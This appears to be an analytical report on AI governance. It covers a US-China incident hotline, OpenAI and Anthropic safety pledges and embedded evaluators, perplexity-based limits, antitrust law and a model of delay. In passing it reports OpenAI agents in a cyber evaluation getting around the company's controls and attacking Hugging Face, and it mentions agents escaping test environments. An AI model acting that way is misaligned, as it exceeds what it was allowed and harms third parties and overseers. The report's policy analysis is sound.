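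It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the incident to California. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. The only remaining category is the fourth, deception. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but California would have to show that they used deceptive techniques against the company and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might also argue that a cyber evaluation is meant to provoke such behaviour, though a test of hacking skill isn't designed to make agents attack a real company.

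### The value of a vague channel

A communication channel can stop a crisis even if its terms are vague. Suppose an American developer's agents break into a Chinese bank. China sees an attack from American servers and may conclude that the US government ordered it. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that, given the distrust between major powers, such an incident "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". US officials wouldn't need a definition of "incident" to know they should call, and an early call with technical evidence and an offer to stop the agents might prevent retaliation.

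Some commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. The hotline was for use "in time of emergency", and that agreement did not define an emergency either. A precise list for AI might have left out the cargo ship case, because few people drafting it would have thought of a chatbot inventing nuclear parts. Negotiating the list could also have taken years, while a working channel lets the two sides learn from real cases. A Tsinghua scholar whose views aisafetychina summarises recommends communicating about incidents and holding talks on terminology at the same time.

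The argument against leaving notice voluntary is that a government often has a reason to keep quiet. Reporting an escape can embarrass a leading company, reveal a secret model or invite demands for compensation. If the terms required notice of every escape into an outside system, the other government could at least take silence to mean that none had happened, and a government that stayed silent about one would be breaking its word. Without that duty, the other government can't infer anything from silence. A government acting in good faith may also fail to give notice, because it can't pass on reports it never collects.

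A phone line also doesn't guarantee an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. It isn't clear who should answer a call about an AI incident. The economic officials who lead the dialogue seem poorly suited to handle a mistaken naval boarding. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so a case like the cargo ship could belong to either channel or to neither.

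The vague version is worth having for incidents that the other side would notice anyway, because the responsible government then wants to be believed. It is much less useful for an escape that leaves no visible trace abroad. The governments could improve it without agreeing on a complete definition. Each could name an office that answers at all hours, and together they could agree on a short list of events that always require a call, such as an AI agent entering the other country's critical infrastructure. For the United States, the list would be useful only if developers had a federal duty to report those events quickly. Lee and Hedlin also want Washington to make its secret testing framework public and binding, and Beijing to give its technical experts real access to companies' models, which each government could do without the other's consent.

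## Safety pledges and agreements between AI companies

AI companies also make safety promises about one another without waiting for governments to act. A company can promise to treat a rival in a certain way, make a pledge that a rival then chooses to match, or agree with other companies to do something together. Only an agreement creates duties between the companies, and it is the kind of promise that competition law restricts.

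### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The stated reason is that a race in the last stage of development might leave no time for adequate safety precautions.

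The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a possible threshold for being close to building AGI, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

The Charter's promise is fairly specific for 2018, but the Charter doesn't appoint anyone to judge whether the conditions have been met, so in practice OpenAI does. Suppose a rival estimates its own chance of building AGI within two years at 60%, while OpenAI's researchers estimate it at 45%. Both estimates could be honest, and OpenAI would have no obligation under its own. OpenAI would also have a strong reason to prefer the lower number, because it could lose much of its business by assisting the rival.

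"Value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" are open to interpretation. They most naturally mean that the project must share the Charter's aims, and Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it as a more safety-focused company. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race, although he is a critic of the company and was referring largely to its commercial success. OpenAI could reply that leading in revenue is different from being close to AGI, or that the two companies are equally close, so nobody has got there "before" it. "Assisting" is also unclear, since it could mean handing over computing power and staff or sending a few suggestions.

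The Charter's promise is probably no longer reliable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement issued on 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, neither repeats the promise nor withdraws it. However, it states that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they work on common standards, and it favours an industry in which many companies succeed. The two positions can be reconciled if the Charter applies only at the very end, after years of ordinary competition. Even so, the plans differ, because the Charter would have OpenAI stop competing and help the leading developer, whereas the November statement would have all developers keep competing within a shared limit.

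A promise can also depend on what rivals do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software engineer, recalls a pledge from Anthropic in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same. The author's objection was that such a pledge never has to be kept, because one of the rivals will always refuse. (Release clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards when a rival proceeds without them, also tie a company's conduct to its competitors'.)

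### A pledge that a rival matched

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He summarises its three steps in a sequel, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with access inside a developer comparable to an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

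Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, whose access Nolan (2026) reported as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's proposals within hours. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match the commitment to embedded evaluators.

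Anthropic and OpenAI made separate pledges, with similar names, to host embedded evaluators. Neither pledge creates an obligation to the other company, so if Anthropic removed its evaluators, OpenAI would have no grounds for complaint and less reason to keep its own. The companies also did not agree on what an embedded evaluator must be able to do, so a company could nominally match the pledge with a team that sees very little and publishes only what the company approves.

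Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access to the company on 15 October. Six employees of METR, the non-profit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

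The evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic excluded the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, but the company aims to share such details after an internal review when the question warrants it. Other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, can't see what the six evaluators learn. Excluding the architecture may also matter for safety, because an evaluator would want to know how a new design worked if it made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

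METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

Other evaluators get less. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

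| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge | No evaluator named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Only tier 3 fits the usual meaning of an embedded evaluator, so saying Anthropic has "several independent evaluators" would be true but suggest more access than most have.

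Much less is known about OpenAI's plans. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* noted only that OpenAI had promised a similar approach, and gave no evaluator, terms or starting date. OpenAI's statement of 30 November discusses common safety standards at length but doesn't mention embedded evaluators. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations by the time it announced its terms.

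### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic set four requirements for evaluators: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. Independence means that evaluators own no part of the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic still chooses them, just as the Accord's signatories choose their own auditors.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the evaluators have ties to Anthropic. According to the article, METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The connection is indirect, and the article offers no evidence that it has influenced any finding, but a public list of METR's funders and recusals would easily address the suspicion. The article also claims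 that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture would have trouble meeting the independence requirement, whatever the money is for.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave. METR can publish criticism but cannot require anyone to act on it.

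In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people are too few to audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and would miss problems in the areas they had no time to reach. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Both can be right, since six people with company laptops will find things that no outsider could, but their finding no problems in areas they never examined is not evidence that those areas are safe.

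### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei's second essay and the OpenAI statement appeared within hours of each other. Both proposed limits on AI development, but Anthropic started with its own conduct and OpenAI asked for limits that all developers would share.

Anthropic postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, says the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns. Amodei denied that an incident had caused it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities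 work to safety and security and was transferring more than 100 other employees. It also isolated the computers it uses to train sensitive models.

Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Amodei said they would make up for some of the lost time. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security in January.

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will know when training begins. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, as the blog concedes, because false statements there carry legal risk. If METR's staff can see the training schedule, they could also confirm the starting date without publishing anything secret.

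Anthropic also promises to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The aim is to slow full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

Several parts of the rule are unclear:

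- The "frontier" could be the industry's or Anthropic's own. If it is the industry's and OpenAI has the best model, a new Claude that only catches up would need no wait.
- Training has no obvious last day. A model might finish pre-training on 1 March and its later training on 1 May. If the 14 days start on 1 May, the rule doesn't clearly stop engineers from using an unfinished version in April.
- Some research serves both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its safety and its usefulness, so Anthropic would have to decide which one the research was "aimed at".

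Even if Anthropic reads every term strictly, the wait is short. Häggström (2026), who thinks developers should stop altogether, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which might be enough to notice a problem in one model but hardly enough to develop a new science of alignment. Amodei presents the rule as a small first step and wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add up to 360 to 540 days.

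The proposed federal law would also require risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and testing by the government or licensed auditors, and it would regulate the pace of development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting the law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to leave compliant companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

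OpenAI proposed two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. These limits can rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

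| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company itself will do | Delay pre-training by at least six weeks; wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Has published its perplexity scores; no limit on its own models yet |
| Does it depend on rivals? | No | Yes, the limits would be shared |
| What ends the restriction | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment; for the wait, 14 days have passed | Developers show sufficient safeguards |
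| Who decides | Anthropic | Not specified |

The Seoul commitments left each company to define "intolerable" for itself. OpenAI's plan would solve this problem by having companies share one threshold, but it doesn't give a number for the first threshold. The statement specifies that the test for passing it should focus on "monitorability", roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, which is also an open term. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that OpenAI has not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

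Both companies have made some sacrifices for caution. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and it complains of making such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Anthropic's promises are small and definite, and it can keep them without other companies' cooperation. OpenAI's idea could restrain the industry much more, but it does not yet restrain any developer.

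### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. To calculate perplexity, one multiplies the probabilities of the n actual tokens, takes the nth root, and divides 1 by the result.

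Suppose a text has three tokens, and model A gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Model B gives each token a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2, and it predicts the text better. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1, but no model can do that with real text, because most sentences could continue in several sensible ways.

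OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. On its own test data, this figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2. New skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged during this seemingly tiny drop.

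Comparing two companies is harder, partly because their systems divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each give a whole passage a probability of 1/4096, but the first company's system divides the passage into six tokens and the second's into four.

| | Tokens | Calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 6 | Sixth root of 4096 | 4 |
| Company 2 | 4 | Fourth root of 4096 | 8 |

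The second model seems twice as uncertain, although both predicted the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring the score per character instead of per token. But they would still have to agree on the test text, because a model trained on a lot of computer code will predict code better than one trained on novels. They would also have to keep that text out of their training data, or a model could score well because it had memorized the text.

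Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported OpenAI's initiative, but according to PYMNTS he cautioned that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pre-training. Teaching models to reason step by step can make them far more capable without lowering their perplexity, as Pachocki concedes in a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as about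 equally intelligent. OpenAI wants to use the measure alongside other evaluations, and this example suggests that those evaluations would have to detect much of the improvement between models.

Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people, which is the subject of OpenAI's first principle. Language models have predicted text better than people for years but remain worse at many jobs, so somebody would have to decide which score corresponds to "too far beyond people". Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach on the data. Near that floor, a small improvement in the score might mean a large gain in intelligence, so setting the limit even slightly wrong could matter a lot in practice.

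Ajeya Cotra of METR still considers it a natural measure to track, and Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. He thinks the scores don't need to be comparable at first, since each company's trend would be informative. That seems right for spotting acceleration, but a limit shared across companies requires comparable scores.

### The Frontier Model Forum and mutual testing

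AI companies have reached a few agreements with one another, mostly about sharing information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founding announcement required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a "strong commitment" to the safety of those models, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

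The announcement defined frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Like the July 2023 White House wording, this excludes a model that only equals the best existing one. The four founding companies can't have meant this literally, since they can't all be ahead of one another. "Strong commitment" is open to interpretation, and an applicant depends on how the existing members interpret it. They would have most reason to reject a developer with weak safety practices, even though its participation might do the most good.

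In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. It covers three subjects:

- vulnerabilities, such as a way to get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The Forum has described the agreement on its website but doesn't appear to have published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires members to report a dangerous capability or only allows them to, or how soon they would have to report it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an early warning could have helped other developers running similar tests, but it isn't public whether the agreement entitled them to one.

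In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users and helping with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on subjects including hallucinations and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Each company relaxed some safeguards so that the other could run its tests.

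OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their tests of each other's models in August 2025. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's hallucination tests when unsure, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than it would like, and that o3 behaved better. An advantage of this kind of testing is that each company had a commercial reason to look hard for the other's faults. But all the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous release. The companies did not publish the terms on which they had given each other access, and neither promised to repeat the tests.

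*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes an agreement to slow down, in which a developer pauses certain work whenever its model fails a set of safety evaluations. The other developers learn of the dangerous capability and pause related work too. The developers resume work only after analysing the problem, adding precautions and reaching certain safety thresholds. The known agreements between the companies cover part of the notification step but none of the joint pause.

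| Developer | Embedded evaluators | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR team in place since October 2026 | Founding member |
| OpenAI | Promised; no start reported by mid-October | Founding member |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed a version of Amodei's proposals | Founding member |
| xAI | Musk endorsed a version of Amodei's proposals | Not a member at the end of 2024 |
| Microsoft | No pledge reported | Founding member |
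| Meta, Amazon | No pledge reported | Joined in 2024 |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | No pledge reported | Not members at the end of 2024 |

The table leaves out the external auditors that Google, Meta and xAI promised to hire under the White House Accord, because the Accord doesn't require the auditors to have the same access as employees.

### What competition law allows

Competition law is one reason companies share information but haven't agreed to slow down. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or cut output, whatever their purpose. They judge most others by their effects. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to start training new models before March, a court could view the agreement as three competitors jointly holding back a better product.

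A 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, makes it difficult for the companies to defend themselves by saying they were protecting the public. The society had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and held that such an argument belonged before Congress. An AI developer that defended a joint delay by citing the dangers of a race would be making much the same argument.

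European law is even more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", although it allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. A court might well treat AI developers differently, because they would be agreeing to delay a risky technology rather than a safety improvement. But they would have to persuade the court that the delay did more for safety than for profits.

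Neither law forbids every exchange between competitors. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns, because such information is technical and doesn't help companies coordinate prices. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is similar. Testing each other's released models and publishing the results should also carry fairly little legal risk. The risk grows when companies exchange plans. If one developer privately tells another that its next model will be ready in March and can do the work of a good accountant, the other learns how urgently it has to compete. Sharing information under the Forum's category of "capabilities of concern" could come close to this when the model is unreleased.

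The law also treats matched pledges differently from agreements. Anthropic may delay its own model for as long as it likes, and OpenAI may read about the delay and do the same, provided that each decides independently. If their executives had first exchanged messages saying "we will if you will", those messages could help prove an agreement. A matched pledge is therefore legally safer than an agreement, partly because it is less reliable. The OpenAI Charter's promise to "stop competing" is a unilateral statement until OpenAI tries to carry it out. OpenAI would then need one of the case-by-case agreements that the Charter mentions, which would be an agreement between competitors.

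Miller reports that Amodei asked in his September essay for an antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The argument for a waiver is that any company that slows down much on its own will lose customers to the others, so antitrust law may block the only arrangement under which they would all be willing to be careful. Congress could keep the waiver narrow by allowing discussion of training limits and safety thresholds but not prices, requiring a government official to attend, and ending the permission after two years unless Congress renewed it.

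Critics object that the companies asking for permission would profit from it. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, since a slower race preserves the leaders' position and new rules burden small companies most. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. These are good reasons to distrust a limit that the leading companies write in private, but weaker reasons to oppose one that a public body sets and applies equally. If the leaders wrote a limit on perplexity, for example, they could set it just above the level they had already reached, so that a challenger would have to stop before catching up.

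Amodei's November proposals would largely avoid the antitrust problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, the companies would be obeying a statute and would need no agreement with one another. American law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby for legislation, even legislation that would hurt their competitors. Altman instead wants to discuss perplexity as part of the companies' promise under the White House Accord to improve their standards, but the Accord doesn't change the Sherman Act. The administration could decide not to sue over a limit agreed at one of its meetings, but state attorneys general and private companies could still sue, and a private company that won could recover three times its losses.

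## When leaving developers out defeats an agreement's purpose

Each agreement described so far leaves out at least one of the ten developers. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the obligation. An auditor who finds a fault in Google's safety controls makes Google's models safer even if nobody audits DeepSeek. But a promise to withhold any model that could design a pathogen achieves much less if another developer publishes such a model a month later.

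### Whose effort counts

Global public goods benefit every country, including those that did nothing to provide them. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorts them by whose effort determines the result. Some depend on a single best effort. If one country builds a rocket that can deflect an asteroid, everyone is safe, and a second rocket adds little. Others depend on the weakest link, as the eradication of smallpox did, because the virus could have spread again from the last country that failed to stop it. A third group depends on everyone's total effort. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions helps slow climate change even if its neighbour doesn't cut its own.

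The table applies this distinction to four obligations that AI developers might accept.

| Obligation | Whose effort counts | If one developer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Everyone's total | Nobody checks that developer, but the other audits keep their value |
| Incident reports | Everyone's total | The others learn from fewer cases |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | The weakest participant for misuse; the total for accidents | Malicious users can switch to its models |
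| Delay | The leaders, until an outsider catches up | The delay stops counting once the outsider releases |

Audits also have a best-effort side. If METR works out a reliable way to audit a laboratory while working inside Anthropic and publishes the method, every other auditor can use it.

Incident reports are mostly still useful when some developers don't share theirs. If ten developers each discover a different way for agents to escape a test environment and two of them keep quiet, the rest can still guard against eight of the ten. Warnings to victims are different, because the developer whose agents broke into a hospital may be the only one that knows they did it, in which case no other developer can warn the hospital.

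Limits on dangerous capabilities are meant to prevent both deliberate misuse and accidents, two purposes that people often confuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the least protected model, so a single careless developer can undo the work of the rest. With accidents, a developer that lowers its own risk also lowers the total risk, even if the others change nothing. Suppose two developers each have a 2% chance per year of a serious escape, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one escape in a year is 3.96%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.5%, the total falls to 2.49%.

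### A simple model of delay

Outsiders can defeat an obligation to delay more easily than any other. As an illustration, suppose the signatories could release a new capability today but wait *d* months. The nearest outsider is *L* months behind them and releases as soon as it can. The capability then first appears after *d* or *L* months, whichever is shorter.

If *L* is 4, a delay of 1.5 months, about as long as Anthropic's current postponement, counts in full. A 12-month delay counts for only 4 months, because the outsider releases in month 4 and the signatories spend the other 8 months withholding something people can already get elsewhere.

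Outsiders may depend on the signatories' work, for example by training on the output of their models. If outsiders are *L* months behind and half of a *d*-month delay passes on to them, they arrive after *L* + *d*/2 months. With a 4-month lag and a 12-month delay, they arrive in month 10 (4 + 6), so the effective delay is 10 months.

| Signatories wait | *L* = 2 | *L* = 4 | *L* = 8 | *L* = 4, half the delay passes on |
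|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 months | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

In the last column, any delay of up to eight months counts in full, and each further month adds half a month.

Repeated short delays can use up the signatories' lead over a developer outside the agreement. If signatories with a four-month lead stop work for 1.5 months before each new generation of models and the outsider carries on, three stops set them back 4.5 months, and they lose the lead. This matters for the waiting periods that Amodei wants the law to require. If six 60-day waits held back the developers bound by the law for the full 12 months or so, and the nearest developer outside it were four months behind, the waits would delay overall progress by 4 to 10 months, depending on how much they also slowed that developer.

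The model leaves out a good deal:

- *L* can change. An outsider may gain customers, investors and staff while the signatories wait, or it may decide to wait too.
- The first release may come from a worse source. If the outsider publishes its model's parameters with weak safeguards, the public may be less safe than if a signatory had released a filtered version earlier.
- A company that holds back a release but keeps using the model for research loses sales without necessarily losing its lead.
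- A month is worth only what people do with it. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its postponement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The last point also applies to people outside the laboratories. Papadatos, a critic of open release, observes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Four months may give a bank plenty of time to repair its systems but be far too short for a hospital.

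### How far behind the outsiders are

Nobody has measured *L* directly, but researchers have measured a similar quantity, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that this gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model can count as caught up even if its score is slightly lower. When Epoch requires the open model to score higher, the gap grows to six months.

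The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure for hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

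CAISI, the American testing centre, also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. For the later GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag in hacking.

The true gap may be wider, partly because open-weight developers may train harder for the public benchmarks that most comparisons rely on. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on a well-known public programming test, but by 36 points on one that CAISI had kept private. Overtraining may explain some of this difference, but the tests also measure different skills. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.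 It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if testers use an outside host that runs the open model badly. Epoch also points out that leading companies don't always release their best models, which its method can't count.

AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and it probably slightly understates what the open models can do, because the institute did nothing special to get the best out of them. It also doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

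The bigger problem is that open-weight developers and outsiders are different groups. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and some outsiders sell only closed models. Epoch's scores give a rough idea of how much *L* depends on which developers are left out. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 came out the day before Muse Spark and scored 149.9, about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Each score is uncertain by several points. Still, if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed on a long delay without Meta, *L* might have been about two months, whatever the Chinese developers did.

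### How much outsiders copy

If outsiders depend heavily on the leaders, a delay lasts longer than you would estimate from *L*. In February 2026, before American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

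If that is accurate, at least one outsider wanted each new model as soon as it came out, and holding back a release would also have held back the copying. But neither accusation shows how many months the copying saved.

Computing power is indirect evidence of what share of a delay would pass on to other developers. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is about 11 times higher, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, less than two points below GPT-5. Moonshot may have learned a lot from other companies' models. It may also have used better training methods, since it built Kimi K2.5 later, or concentrated on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Nobody can yet say what the share is, so the figure of one half in the model is a guess.

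### Release clauses in company policies

A developer that worries about being the only one to hold back can write a release clause into its policy, allowing it to relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without similar ones.

| Company | What triggers the clause | Limits on what the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | Four conditions, described below |
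| Google DeepMind (2025) | Its adoption of the framework "may depend on" whether others "adopt similar protocols" | None in the clause |
| Meta (2025) | A rival's model already has the dangerous ability, so Meta's doesn't "uniquely" enable it | None; the threshold itself moves |

Each company decides for itself whether its clause applies. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. It also promises to announce the adjustment publicly, which would at least let outsiders know that it had used the clause. Meta's wording doesn't require any announcement. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may change or remove its clause.

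The argument for release clauses is that one firm's restraint may only drive its customers to a less careful firm. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power to serve customers.

Critics worry that one firm's exception can lead to another's. Barrett (1999) uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe the underlying problem. In this game, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Without an authority above them, the players may be unable to sustain cooperation, and in a single-round game they can't.

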